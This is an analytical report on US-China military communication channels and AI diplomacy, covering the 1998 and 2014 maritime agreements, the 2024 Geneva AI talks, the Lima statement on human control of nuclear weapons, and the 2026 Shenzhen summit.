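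Xi has been removing senior officers since 2023. Li Shangfu lost his post as defence minister that October over corruption, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *2024 China Military Power Report* (2024) found that corruption cases had affected every service. The removals have continued, with Vice Admiral Zhao Xiaozhe expelled in October 2026.

Changes of defence minister have not stopped the talks. Xi agreed to resume military contacts in November 2023, between Li's departure and Dong's appointment. China had no defence minister at the time, so the decision evidently didn't depend on one.

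The removals may have made officers more cautious about what they say abroad. An officer who has seen his superiors removed has good reason to keep to written instructions, though this is a guess, since officers do not discuss their motives in public. Recent Chinese delegation heads have held modest ranks, but their American counterparts were also middle-ranking, so the difference from earlier delegations may not mean much. For a foreign government, offices and signed texts are more reliable than a good relationship with one general.

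### The agreements of 1998 and 2014

The American defence secretary, William Cohen, and his Chinese counterpart, Chi Haotian, signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) in Beijing on 19 January 1998. The agreement followed a tense period in which China fired missiles in exercises aimed at Taiwan. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998) provides for an annual meeting of two or three days, working groups of specialists, and special meetings on particular concerns if both sides want them. An admiral or a general must lead each delegation, and foreign ministry staff may attend as members.

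The agreement sets no rules on how close a ship may come to another or what a pilot should do. It lists these matters only as possible topics for discussion. Both sides must accept the agenda, and a side that cannot attend must say so in writing. Either side can end the agreement with three months' notice.

The two countries agreed on actual rules sixteen years later. At their California summit in June 2013, Xi suggested to Obama that the two militaries explore ways to build confidence. Working groups of military officials later negotiated for eight weeks, including five week-long meetings, according to *When Eagle Meets Dragon*. The defence ministers, Chuck Hagel and Chang Wanquan, signed two memoranda in November 2014.

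One memorandum sets rules for safe encounters. Its preamble, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters* (2014), refers to encounters between "naval vessels and military aircraft" and traces the rules to the presidents' discussion in California. At first the memorandum had rules only for ships, but the two sides promised to add rules for encounters between aircraft by the end of 2015. They signed the addition on 15 and 18 September 2015, a week before Xi's promise on commercial hacking in Washington, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Rules of Behavior for Safety of Air and Maritime Encounters (Supplement)* (2015).

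Under the other memorandum, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities Confidence-Building Measures Mechanism* (2014), each side tells the other about important statements of defence policy and may invite observers to its exercises. Despite the title, neither side has to announce an exercise in advance. The arrangement is voluntary, and either side can end it by writing to the other. It names the Defence Ministry's Foreign Affairs Office to act for China, and officers of about colonel's rank review each year's exchanges. A further annex covers the telephone link between the two defence ministries.

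Zhou Bo, a fellow of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, welcomed the result. In *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done*, Zhou (2015) called it the first time the two militaries had concluded confidence-building measures, which leaves out the 1998 agreement, the MMCA. *In Confidence*, from the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative at the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly judged that the MMCA had achieved little until then.

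### Why the talks stop and start

On 1 April 2001, a Chinese navy fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane over the South China Sea. Kan's study reports that the PLA had begun intercepting such flights aggressively in December 2000. The American plane made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, and the PLA detained its crew of 24 for 11 days. The 1998 agreement (MMCA) had given the pilots no rules to follow, and the dispute went directly to top leaders. China's leader, Jiang Zemin, demanded an apology and compensation.

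Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary, then restricted contacts with the PLA. Both governments have interrupted military talks.

| Year | Cause | Who cut or limited contact | How it resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Killing of protesters in Beijing | United States | President Clinton's government re-engaged China in autumn 1993 |
| 1999 | NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | China | Defence officials agreed on a programme of contacts the next January |
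| 2001 | The aircraft collision | United States | Defence talks resumed in late 2002, after Jiang visited President Bush in Texas |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | China | Xi and President Biden agreed to restore contact in November 2023 |

A smaller breach came in December 2020, when the PLA failed to appear at a scheduled maritime meeting, less than two months after it had joined the working group on crisis communications. American commanders accused China of not honouring its agreements. The Chinese navy answered that the United States had tried to impose an agenda China had not accepted. Both sides could cite the 1998 agreement, which requires consent to the agenda and written notice from an absent party. The agreement sets no penalty for staying away and gives no one the power to rule on disputes.

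Beijing suspended the maritime talks in August 2022 for a reason unrelated to safety at sea. Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan, which China claims. The talks resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. The Pentagon found that during the suspension the PLA "largely denied, cancelled, and ignored" its requests and regular meetings until weeks before Xi met Biden in November 2023.

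The Pentagon concluded that China uses military contact to send political signals. The Pentagon has an interest in saying so, but the Chinese account is similar. Fakti's *China and the United States strengthen military cooperation* reports that Chen Xi, a Chinese Defence Ministry spokesman, stressed in October 2026 that diplomacy between the two presidents sets the direction of military relations. PLA officers attend meetings when the leadership wants the relationship to look stable and stay away when it wants to show displeasure, especially about Taiwan.

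Other disputes have done less damage. The 2025 tariff dispute didn't end the maritime talks, which took place in Shanghai that April and in Hawaii in November. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*, described the two militaries as gradually restoring contact after months of trade tension. Trade disputes may slow military contact without stopping it, though one year is a small sample.

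The channels also do not all reopen at the same time. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of the US Indo-Pacific Command, spoke by video with the PLA's Southern Theater commander in September 2024. His next reported contact at that level came almost two years later, in August 2026, when he met in Canada with General Yang Zhibin of the Eastern Theater Command. Yang's command faces Taiwan, so he is the officer an American commander would most need to reach in a crisis there.

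### Intercepts before and after

The Pentagon's 2023 report counted more than 180 risky PLA intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, and about 100 cases of risky behaviour in the air towards allies and partners, according to Fox News' *White House steps up effort to repair China relations*. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Pentagon releases footage of hundreds of 'highly concerning' aircraft intercepts* reported that the intercepts of American aircraft exceeded the total for the previous decade. The average therefore rose from fewer than 18 a year to about 90.

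These incidents involved flying very close to another aircraft, doing acrobatics near it, or releasing flares and chaff (strips of material that confuse radar) in front of it. There were dangerous encounters at sea too. ASPI's *China's air and maritime coercion* describes one from June 2023, when a Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait.

The Pentagon's 2024 report found fewer risky intercepts of American aircraft since late 2023. It gave no number, so outsiders cannot tell how large the drop was. The Pentagon also decides which intercepts count as risky, and intercepts could fall if American aircraft flew less often.

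If the drop was real, the maritime talks probably didn't cause it, because it began in late 2023, months before they resumed in April 2024. Beijing's suspension of the talks doesn't explain the earlier rise either, which began in autumn 2021, almost a year before the suspension. The rules for encounters between aircraft had been in place since 2015, before both the rise and the drop.

An instruction from China's leadership fits the dates better. Official Chinese statements defended the intercepts as justified countermeasures, and the Pentagon argued that this suggested central coordination rather than a few reckless officers. Leaders who had encouraged the intercepts could also have curbed them around the November summit.

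Two incidents involving Australia, a US ally, also suggest that the restraint was meant for Americans, though they prove little. In May 2024 a Chinese fighter fired flares in the path of an Australian navy helicopter that was helping to enforce UN sanctions on North Korea. In October 2025 China and Australia traded accusations over another encounter, over the South China Sea, according to Asia Society's *PLA Watch* (2025). If Chinese pilots had simply learned to fly more safely, Australians should have noticed it as well.

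Safety rules also don't settle the main dispute, which is whether American ships and aircraft should be operating near China at all. The Pentagon believes the PLA intercepts aircraft to push the United States out of areas that China claims. In its account of the May 2026 Hawaii meeting, the PLA Navy objected to American close-in reconnaissance and to "provocation" in the name of free navigation (*Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety*, Global Times, 2026).

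### The ships that the agreements leave out

China relies mainly on its coast guard and maritime militia to enforce its claims at sea, according to the Pentagon's 2024 report. The militia's vessels, many of them fishing boats, work for the state but are not warships. The navy usually stays further back, ready to step in. Nghiên cứu Biển Đông's *United State 2024 report on military and security developments involving China* reports that about 195 militia vessels a day were in the South China Sea in 2023, 35% more than in 2022.

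The 2014 rules cover only naval vessels and military aircraft, but many of the most dangerous encounters involve Chinese ships that do not belong to the PLA Navy. This creates a counterpart mismatch, because the navy can promise that its destroyers will keep their distance from American destroyers but cannot make that promise for the other ships. From August 2023, Chinese vessels harassed or blocked at least eight Philippine missions to resupply an outpost on Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef. Some ships collided, and Philippine sailors were hurt in two of the incidents.

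Most of these clashes were with the Philippines, so no agreement between the American and Chinese militaries would have applied directly. They still concern Washington because the United States has a defence treaty with the Philippines. Chinese coast guard ships are nonetheless bound by international regulations against collisions, which apply to every vessel, as the 2014 memorandum recognises.

The gap comes from the wording of the agreements, not from a lack of power in Beijing. According to the Pentagon, the Southern Theater Command can, when it needs to, take charge of the coast guard and militia ships that enforce China's claims. So the CMC could order them to follow the same rules as the navy. It has probably chosen not to, since Beijing treats these ships as police working in Chinese waters and would not want to discuss their conduct with a foreign military.

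In August 2025 a Chinese coast guard ship chasing a Philippine patrol vessel ran into a PLA Navy destroyer. If the Philippine vessel had been an American warship, the 2014 rules would have covered the destroyer but not the coast guard ship.

The United States sends its coast guard to the maritime talks, including the November 2026 meeting in Shanghai. Published accounts of that meeting mention only the PLA Navy on the Chinese side.

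### The talks of 2026

Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026 gave the military talks a new task. On 26 September China's Foreign Ministry announced that the Chinese and US militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The diplomats could announce the memorandum because the two presidents had agreed to it, but the military had to write it.

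The White House left the memorandum out of its published results. UDN pointed out that the Chinese announcement did not specify whether the memorandum would create a new hotline, set procedures for existing ones or define which events should trigger a call.

The crisis communications working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says Senior Colonel Wang Wei, deputy director of the Americas and Oceania bureau in the PLA's international cooperation office, led the Chinese delegation. Cynthia Carras, a Pentagon official responsible for China policy, led the Americans. They discussed extra channels for managing a crisis and ways to communicate quickly during one. Portuguese newspaper Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* called it the group's first meeting, while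 Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) called it the fourth. The Chinese count presumably starts with the October 2020 video meeting.

The maritime talks followed in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, while Xi and Trump were meeting in Shenzhen. The PLA Navy hosted Pentagon officials and officers from the US Indo-Pacific Command, Pacific Fleet, air force and coast guard. The two sides reviewed how each had followed the 2014 rules over the year and settled the agenda for 2027. Agreeing on the agenda a year ahead is a sensible precaution after the 2020 dispute, though neither side gave that as the reason.

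Both working groups met on schedule but had not produced the memorandum by early December. The South China Morning Post reported that differing views inside the US administration had slowed progress, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*. The Chinese side had publicly announced a commitment. Negotiators therefore have to deal with divisions within the US government as well as the Chinese one.

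Even with a signed memorandum, China might not answer a call in a crisis. The two governments agreed in November 2023 to restore the military hotline that Beijing had cut off the year before, but they have made little use of it. Kurt Campbell, a senior official in the Biden administration, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2025 that China had resisted codifying "even basic rules of the road", as quoted in The Watch. That is too strong, given the rules of 2014 and 2015, but it is a fairer complaint about crisis calls, which China has kept the freedom not to answer.

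### What a promise on military AI would need

Chinese leaders have already spoken about human control of nuclear weapons, but no PLA officers attended the Geneva talks on AI in 2024. Officers would need to take part in negotiating any promise about the conduct of the armed forces. The Office for International Military Cooperation would naturally lead a Chinese delegation, since it already handles relations with the Pentagon, but it would need to bring officers from whichever part of the PLA had to change its behaviour. The list below is an inference from how the PLA divides its work, because China has never published one.

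| Subject of the promise | PLA bodies that would have to be present |
|---|---|
| Drones and crewless ships near American forces | Navy, air force and the theatre commands |
| AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons | Joint Staff Department and Rocket Force |
| AI agents in military hacking | Cyberspace Force, which has been directly under the CMC since April 2024 |
| Testing AI weapons before they enter service | The CMC's Equipment Development Department |

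Xi would have to approve any of these. For the 2014 agreements, for example, he raised the idea with Obama, military officers wrote the texts, the defence ministers signed them, and officers have since reviewed them with the Americans. The serious negotiations took only eight weeks, but began more than a year after the presidents first discussed the subject.

Crewless ships and aircraft look like the easiest place to start. The PLA Navy already meets American officers twice a year about encounters at sea, and the two sides have already added annexes to both 2014 memoranda. An annex on how a drone should behave near a crewed ship would use existing people and procedures. But it would not cover the coast guard's drones unless the text named them.

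The PLA has tended to attend meetings when Xi wanted a summit to go well or had just come from one, and it has stayed away over Taiwan and over an agenda it disliked. A military AI agreement that worked only through meetings would therefore probably stop working after the next serious quarrel about Taiwan, when both sides would need it most. A better agreement would set rules that applied whether or not the two sides were meeting, as the 2014 rules did on paper throughout the break in meetings from 2022 to 2024. Those rules did not prevent the intercepts of those years, but they gave the Pentagon a written standard to judge them by.

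An agreement on military AI would be harder to check than one on ships and aircraft. When a fighter flies too close, the other crew sees it and can film it, and the Pentagon has published such footage. An American officer watching a Chinese drone cannot tell whether a person or a program chose its course, and he could not tell whether a commander in Beijing had followed a rule about AI in nuclear decisions. For others to check its compliance, the PLA would have to show them how its systems work, and even its agreement on exercises lets it decide what foreign observers may see.

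## The Geneva talks of May 2024

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Neither side listed anyone from its armed forces or defence ministry. China sent diplomats and officials from four civilian bodies that fund, plan or regulate AI, and put a diplomat in charge. The talks lasted one day and produced no agreement, and the two governments did not hold talks devoted to AI again until September 2026. Some American analysts blame the lack of progress on China's choice of delegates.

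### The mandate from Woodside

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to the talks on 15 November 2023 at a summit in Woodside, California, which Chinese officials call the San Francisco meeting. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the mandate was a single sentence in which the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through talks between the governments. The leaders named no ministries and set no date. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Biden told reporters AI experts from the two countries would meet to discuss risk and safety.

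Washington described the agreement as one to discuss dangerous AI systems, while China described it more broadly. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) mentioned neither risk nor safety. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2023) compared the two governments' statements and found the Chinese one vaguer, with AI listed beside subjects such as counter-narcotics as a field for cooperation.

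The American readout also listed export control enforcement among the subjects for separate consultations. An American delegate in Geneva could therefore refer Chinese complaints about chips to those consultations. But they deal with how to apply the rules, and Beijing objected to the rules themselves.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, believed that Xi and Wang Yi had authorised the talks out of conviction but felt much less urgency than the Americans. He told the Los Angeles Times that they expected a long process (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026).

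American officials kept public expectations low. On a press call four days before the meeting, they said the talks would focus on risk and safety, especially in advanced systems, and would not aim for "any particular deliverables", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). Han's *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'* (2024) reported that they expected no joint statement. Each side would explain its domestic rules and what it meant by "risk" and "safety". Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024) presented the meeting as the first in a series.

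### Who went to Geneva

Both governments published lists of the institutions in the delegations, and the two lists agree. The White House published the American list. The MFA department that led the talks posted the Chinese list on its social media account, and Geopolitechs (2024) translated it.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Yang Tao, director-general of the MFA's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs | Tarun Chhabra, the White House's senior director for technology and national security; Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology |
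| Other participants | MOST, NDRC, CAC, MIIT, and the office of the Party's foreign affairs commission | Officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department |
| Bodies with a stake in AI that neither list includes | PLA, Ministry of National Defence, MOFCOM, Ministry of State Security, Ministry of Public Security | Defense Department, intelligence agencies |

The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours. Six Chinese bodies shared about nine seats, so most must have sent only one or two people. The Chinese government named nobody except Yang, so outsiders don't know whether the CAC sent someone who reviews chatbots or someone who arranges foreign visits. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks*, published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes the officials on both sides as mid-level.

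The oddest feature of the Chinese delegation was the absence of the trade ministry, MOFCOM. Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department, which runs US export controls, did attend. Beijing would probably have sent MOFCOM if it had planned a serious negotiation over chips. Commerce's presence doesn't show that the Americans wanted to discuss chips, since the department also housed the new US AI Safety Institute.

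### What each Chinese body could have promised

With instructions from home, each body could have offered what its powers allowed at the time. The list below is inferred from those powers, since no account of the meeting records offers by individual bodies.

| Chinese body | Could have promised | Could not have promised |
|---|---|---|
| MFA | More meetings; Chinese support for a text at the United Nations | That any company or other ministry would change its conduct |
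| MOST | Joint research, exchanges of scientists, more state money for safety research | Safety tests on companies' products |
| NDRC | Information about plans for data centres; perhaps a hearing for American proposals among the ministries | Limits on what a model may do |
| CAC | Extra tests for chatbots offered to the Chinese public | Tests on models that companies keep in-house |
| MIIT | Exchanges between its testing institutes and American ones; an effort to organise voluntary pledges by companies | A binding halt to the training of a dangerous model |
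| Office of the Party's foreign affairs commission | To take a proposal to Xi, who chairs the commission | To carry out the proposal itself |

The CAC's filing procedure gave it the firmest power over anything the Americans wanted to discuss, but the procedure covered only chatbots offered to the public. The Americans had emphasized advanced systems, and many of the dangers they feared could arise before a company released a model.

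At that earlier stage MIIT could have helped only by persuasion, as its academy did seven months later with the December pledge. Nobody on the Chinese side could have promised anything about conduct outside civilian control, such as military use of AI or state hacking, though the office of the foreign affairs commission could have taken the matter to Xi.

The American delegation was also limited in what it could promise. The State Department's cyber ambassador, Nathaniel Fick, said in June 2024 that the American approach relied on voluntary commitments by developers, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). A Project Syndicate commentary that August argued that two recent Supreme Court rulings had set a high bar for regulating code, because they supported treating it as protected speech. The federal government had broad authority over military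 AI and, arguably, over chip exports. The Americans could therefore have promised most on military use and exports, but they listed no defence official in their delegation and had not come to negotiate exports.

### Why a regional department led

The Foreign Ministry has not explained why it gave the talks to Yang Tao's department, which covers North America. The simplest explanation is that the talks came out of a summit with the American president, and the department handles what the two presidents agree. It was also following up other promises from the Woodside summit. According to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024), the top generals had spoken by telephone in December, lower-ranking officers had met in January, and talks on fentanyl were under way. AI was one part of the relationship that these officials were trying to steady.

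The arms control department knew more about weapons and international rules, but putting it in charge would have suggested that China was ready for arms control on AI. Beijing had refused to sign an American declaration on military uses of AI that more than 50 other governments supported. A regional department could talk about AI in general without raising that expectation.

A technical ministry would have had trouble leading the others. MIIT, MOST and the NDRC had equal rank, and no public document had put any of them in charge of AI. The MFA at least had the formal task of guiding other departments' dealings with foreigners, and the State Department provided one of the heads of the American delegation. DT Next's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, a Reuters preview, named only the MFA and the NDRC as the Chinese side. That fits reports that the leadership had quietly asked the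 NDRC to coordinate AI policy, though American officials may simply have heard about those two first.

Yang's department was a sensible choice for opening a channel, but it was poorly suited to comparing how each country tests its models because its staff would have had to leave almost all of that work to the other ministries.

### The two readouts

The governments published separate accounts on 15 May. The official English version of China's account is CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), on the State Council's website.

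| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | The two sides exchanged views on AI safety and managing risk | The two sides exchanged views on risks and on how to govern them, and recognised that AI brings both opportunities and risks |
| Benefits | AI should help developing and developed countries alike, and must be safe, secure and trustworthy to do so | AI should put people first and be beneficial, safe and fair; the two sides also discussed using it for economic and social development |
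| Global governance | Keep building a global consensus on safe AI | The United Nations should be the main channel for a global framework and standards |
| US restrictions | Not mentioned | China objected to American restrictions on it in AI |
| Misuse of AI | The United States raised concerns about misuse, "including by the PRC" | Not mentioned |
| What comes next | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

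The two readouts are similar on risks, partly because they contain so little about them. Neither mentions a specific danger, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control. The Japan Times reported that both sides had stressed a shared wish to avoid a nuclear war set off by a computer, but neither readout mentions nuclear weapons.

The United States and China disagreed more about global governance than it appears. According to China-US Focus, China wanted a bigger role for the United Nations, where every country has a voice, partly to keep American companies and the American government from dominating the rules. American officials took part in UN talks but put most of their effort into the G7, a group of rich democracies that excludes China. A "global consensus" could therefore mean one that Washington and its allies had reached first.

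China's complaint about restrictions does not mention chips. CGTN translated the wording as "restrictions and repression", and Geopolitechs as "restrictions and pressure". RSIS took it as a clear reference to export controls, the obvious reading. The complaint may also have covered software, because Reuters had reported that month that the Biden administration was considering limiting exports of the most advanced AI models.

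The American complaint is harder to interpret because the White House gave no examples of misuse. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reported that American officials had told reporters before the meeting that China was rapidly deploying AI in civilian, military and national security fields, often in ways that undermined American and allied security. If the American delegation repeated this in Geneva, it was complaining to officials who had no authority over the Chinese military.

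Each government published its own accusation and left out the other's. *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan) described this contrast immediately. The two sides issued no joint statement, as the Americans had predicted, and neither announced a date for another meeting. But China called the talks the first meeting of an "inter-governmental dialogue", which implied that more would follow.

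### Did the choice of delegates decide the outcome?

Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the United States sent technical experts to Geneva to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, argue that this mismatch pulled the discussion towards politics and trade.

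The published lists support this only in part. Four of the six Chinese bodies did technical or regulatory work on AI. A White House official and a State Department official led the American side, and neither list mentions a scientist or an engineer. MacCarthy and Schonander also say the meeting was about military applications, which neither readout supports. Singer may still be right about the individuals, since a ministry with one seat could easily have given it to someone from its international office.

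Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the American delegation had come with high hopes, but that the Chinese side treated worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. The attendees were speaking two years later, when Washington was considering new talks, and may remember their hopes as higher than they were. Sullivan was not listed among the participants, but his staff helped lead the delegation. He gives a milder account in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), writing that the meeting had no significant results but that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work.

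The talks would have ended without an agreement even if China had sent its best AI engineers, because both governments had planned a first exchange of views and the Americans had ruled out a joint statement beforehand.

Export controls better explain how the day went. Sullivan said that Chinese officials naturally see an American proposal to limit any capability as "a trap", and the prospect of new limits on AI models must have strengthened that suspicion. Different delegates would almost certainly have made the same complaint, because it was government policy. When Wang Yi met Sullivan in Beijing that August, he too urged the United States to stop suppressing China in trade and technology, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). Wang was a Politburo member, far senior to anyone who had been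 in Geneva.

Part of the trouble was that the two sides wanted different things. According to China-US Focus, the Chinese delegates proposed joint research projects, which MOST could have carried out. *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* reports that American officials had ruled out technical collaboration. The United States therefore rejected the offer that the Chinese delegation was best able to keep. Singer reports that Washington also rejected a trade of "chips for safety", in which it would have eased its controls in return for Chinese safety measures.

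The Americans wanted to discuss systems more capable than any that Chinese officials expected to deal with soon. Sullivan thought that Beijing was less preoccupied than Washington with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and so saw the risk of losing control of AI as abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that the Chinese were so uninterested or unaware of the risks, because Chinese technologists follow the American industry closely. Both men could be right, since what engineers in Chinese laboratories knew may not have shaped the instructions given to a diplomat from the North America department.

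Chinese scholars quoted in Global Times blamed Washington. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said the Americans treated AI as a field of strategic competition and their hardliners would not change. This account of American motives is incomplete, because Washington had asked to discuss shared risks. But it is fair about the limits of cooperation, since American officials were preparing new restrictions while asking for it.

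Beijing's aims seem to have mostly determined whom it sent. A government that wanted to protest against restrictions and look responsible abroad had little reason to send its best model testers. If the officials' lack of authority had been the main obstacle, at least one participant would probably have described an American proposal that the Chinese side liked but could not accept, but none of their accounts does.

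Better-chosen delegates might still have made a modest start. Specialists from CAC and MIIT could have spent an afternoon comparing test methods with their American counterparts without needing any new powers. Beijing seems to have seen the value of such exchanges later. In 2026 it wanted technical talks rather than political ones and took weeks to consider which ministries should go, according to a source cited by Quartz (2026).

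### Why no second round followed

At first, neither side treated the Geneva talks as a failure. Fick said in June that the United States wanted to continue the talks, and suggested that the two countries exchange information on how each aligns its most advanced systems with human values.

Sullivan met Wang Yi in Beijing on 27 and 28 August, and according to the Chinese account they agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with Chinese Communist Party* (2024) did not mention a second round, only "progress and next steps" on the Woodside commitments, including AI. Sullivan also discussed AI with Xi on 29 August, according to the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).

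The Chinese account of the August meeting lists a second round of AI talks and a video call between military commanders in the same sentence. The same two men had approved both. The call took place in September, but the second round of AI talks never did. It was harder to arrange than a call between two officers because it needed an agenda that both sides could accept, and they had been far apart in Geneva.

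The American election in November is probably the better explanation for the delay. Export controls alone cannot explain it, because Wang and Sullivan agreed to another round in the same meeting at which they argued about technology. RSIS had warned in May that a Trump administration might suspend the talks, and Beijing had little reason to spend effort on a dialogue that might end in January. The election's role is inferred from the timing, as neither government has publicly said why it set no date.

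The election did not stop all work on AI. Biden and Xi made a joint statement on human control of nuclear weapons in Lima that November, after Trump had won. Sullivan says it took more than a year to negotiate, so the work must have begun before Geneva. In the last months of Biden's term, his officials may have preferred a single sentence from the two presidents to another long meeting between their subordinates.

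Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to take up the dialogue, but that they favoured a hands-off approach to AI and showed little interest. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* calls the gap that followed a two-year freeze. By May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to restart the dialogue, the Americans had a new reason to talk. Anthropic's Mythos model had shown how much damage a capable AI system could do to computer networks, and officials in both capitals were alarmed.

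## Leaders' statements on human control of weapons

Unlike the delegates in Geneva, the two presidents could make promises for their countries' armed forces, and in China only Xi had that authority. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the agreement. Two years later, after Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, the two leaders reportedly agreed to keep humans involved in military operations more widely. The source for this second agreement is a television interview with Bessent, an American official.

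### Arms control talks before Lima

American and Chinese officials had already tried to discuss nuclear weapons at a lower level. On 6 November 2023 Sun Xiaobo, the head of the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, met Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, in Washington. It was the first such meeting in about five years. The Americans asked China to be more open about its nuclear forces and to discuss practical ways of reducing risk.

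Those forces were growing fast. The Pentagon estimated in 2023 that China had 500 operational warheads and would probably have more than 1,000 by 2030, many of them at higher readiness, according to BusinessLIVE's *Humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms, Biden and Xi agree* (2024). Missiles at higher readiness can fire sooner, which could leave commanders less time to decide whether a warning of attack is real and tempt them to rely on software.

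Sun's department could explain Chinese policy and negotiate a text, but it had no say over how the Rocket Force, the PLA branch that operates China's land-based missiles, handled such a warning.

The two sides never held a second round. On 17 July 2024 the Foreign Ministry announced that China had suspended discussions about one, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. Beijing had also broken off the maritime talks over Taiwan two years earlier, so neither diplomats nor naval officers could keep their talks separate from that dispute.

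In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to match promises by the United States, Britain and France that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons. Neither did so at the time.

At the Woodside summit in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed only to hold talks on AI. Shortly before the summit, the South China Morning Post had reported that they were about to pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads.

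### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's official summary also included the point about nuclear weapons, BusinessLIVE reported.

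It is unclear which officials prepared the wording. According to the same report, the Geneva talks were not thought to have touched on nuclear decisions, although The Japan Times had reported that both sides there wanted to avoid a nuclear war started by a computer. The text probably went through Wang Yi, whom Sullivan had met in Beijing that August and who could take it directly to Xi.

The wording is narrow, because "the decision to use nuclear weapons" most naturally means the final order to launch. A government could leave that order to humans and still let AI detect incoming missiles, judge whether the attack was real and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide might then do whatever the AI recommended. "Affirmed the need" is also weaker than "will", so in the terms used earlier, the statement is closer to a stated position than to a promise of conduct.

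Xi probably gave up little by making the statement, since it probably described what both countries already did. The United States had published a policy of human control in 2022. The Chinese Communist Party has always insisted that its top leaders hold the authority to use nuclear weapons, and no leader in Xi's position would want to hand it to a program. The statement was still useful because it gave officials on both sides agreed wording to build on. No follow-up talks are publicly known.

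### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The next day Bessent described the result to the broadcaster CNBC in three different ways, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* recorded. He used "SI", short for "super intelligence", which is the Trump administration's name for AI:

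- humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

The first of these versions would require a person to take part every time a program chose a target, while the last would let an officer approve an attack in the morning and leave the rest to software. Bessent did not say which version the two presidents had discussed or what made an operation "major".

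Trump's own remarks were vaguer and, as reported, did not mention weapons. He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and told reporters at the White House that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). He also told NBC that both favoured at least some minimum limits on super intelligence, but when asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*).

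According to the American broadcaster VOA, no written statement released after the talks included the agreement that Bessent described. In the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The readout does not mention military AI, so his statement could apply to chatbots, power stations or missiles. It also attributes the statement to Xi alone, whereas it describes an action plan for the overall relationship as something "the two sides agreed" to draw up. The PLA's English-language news site republished the same text.

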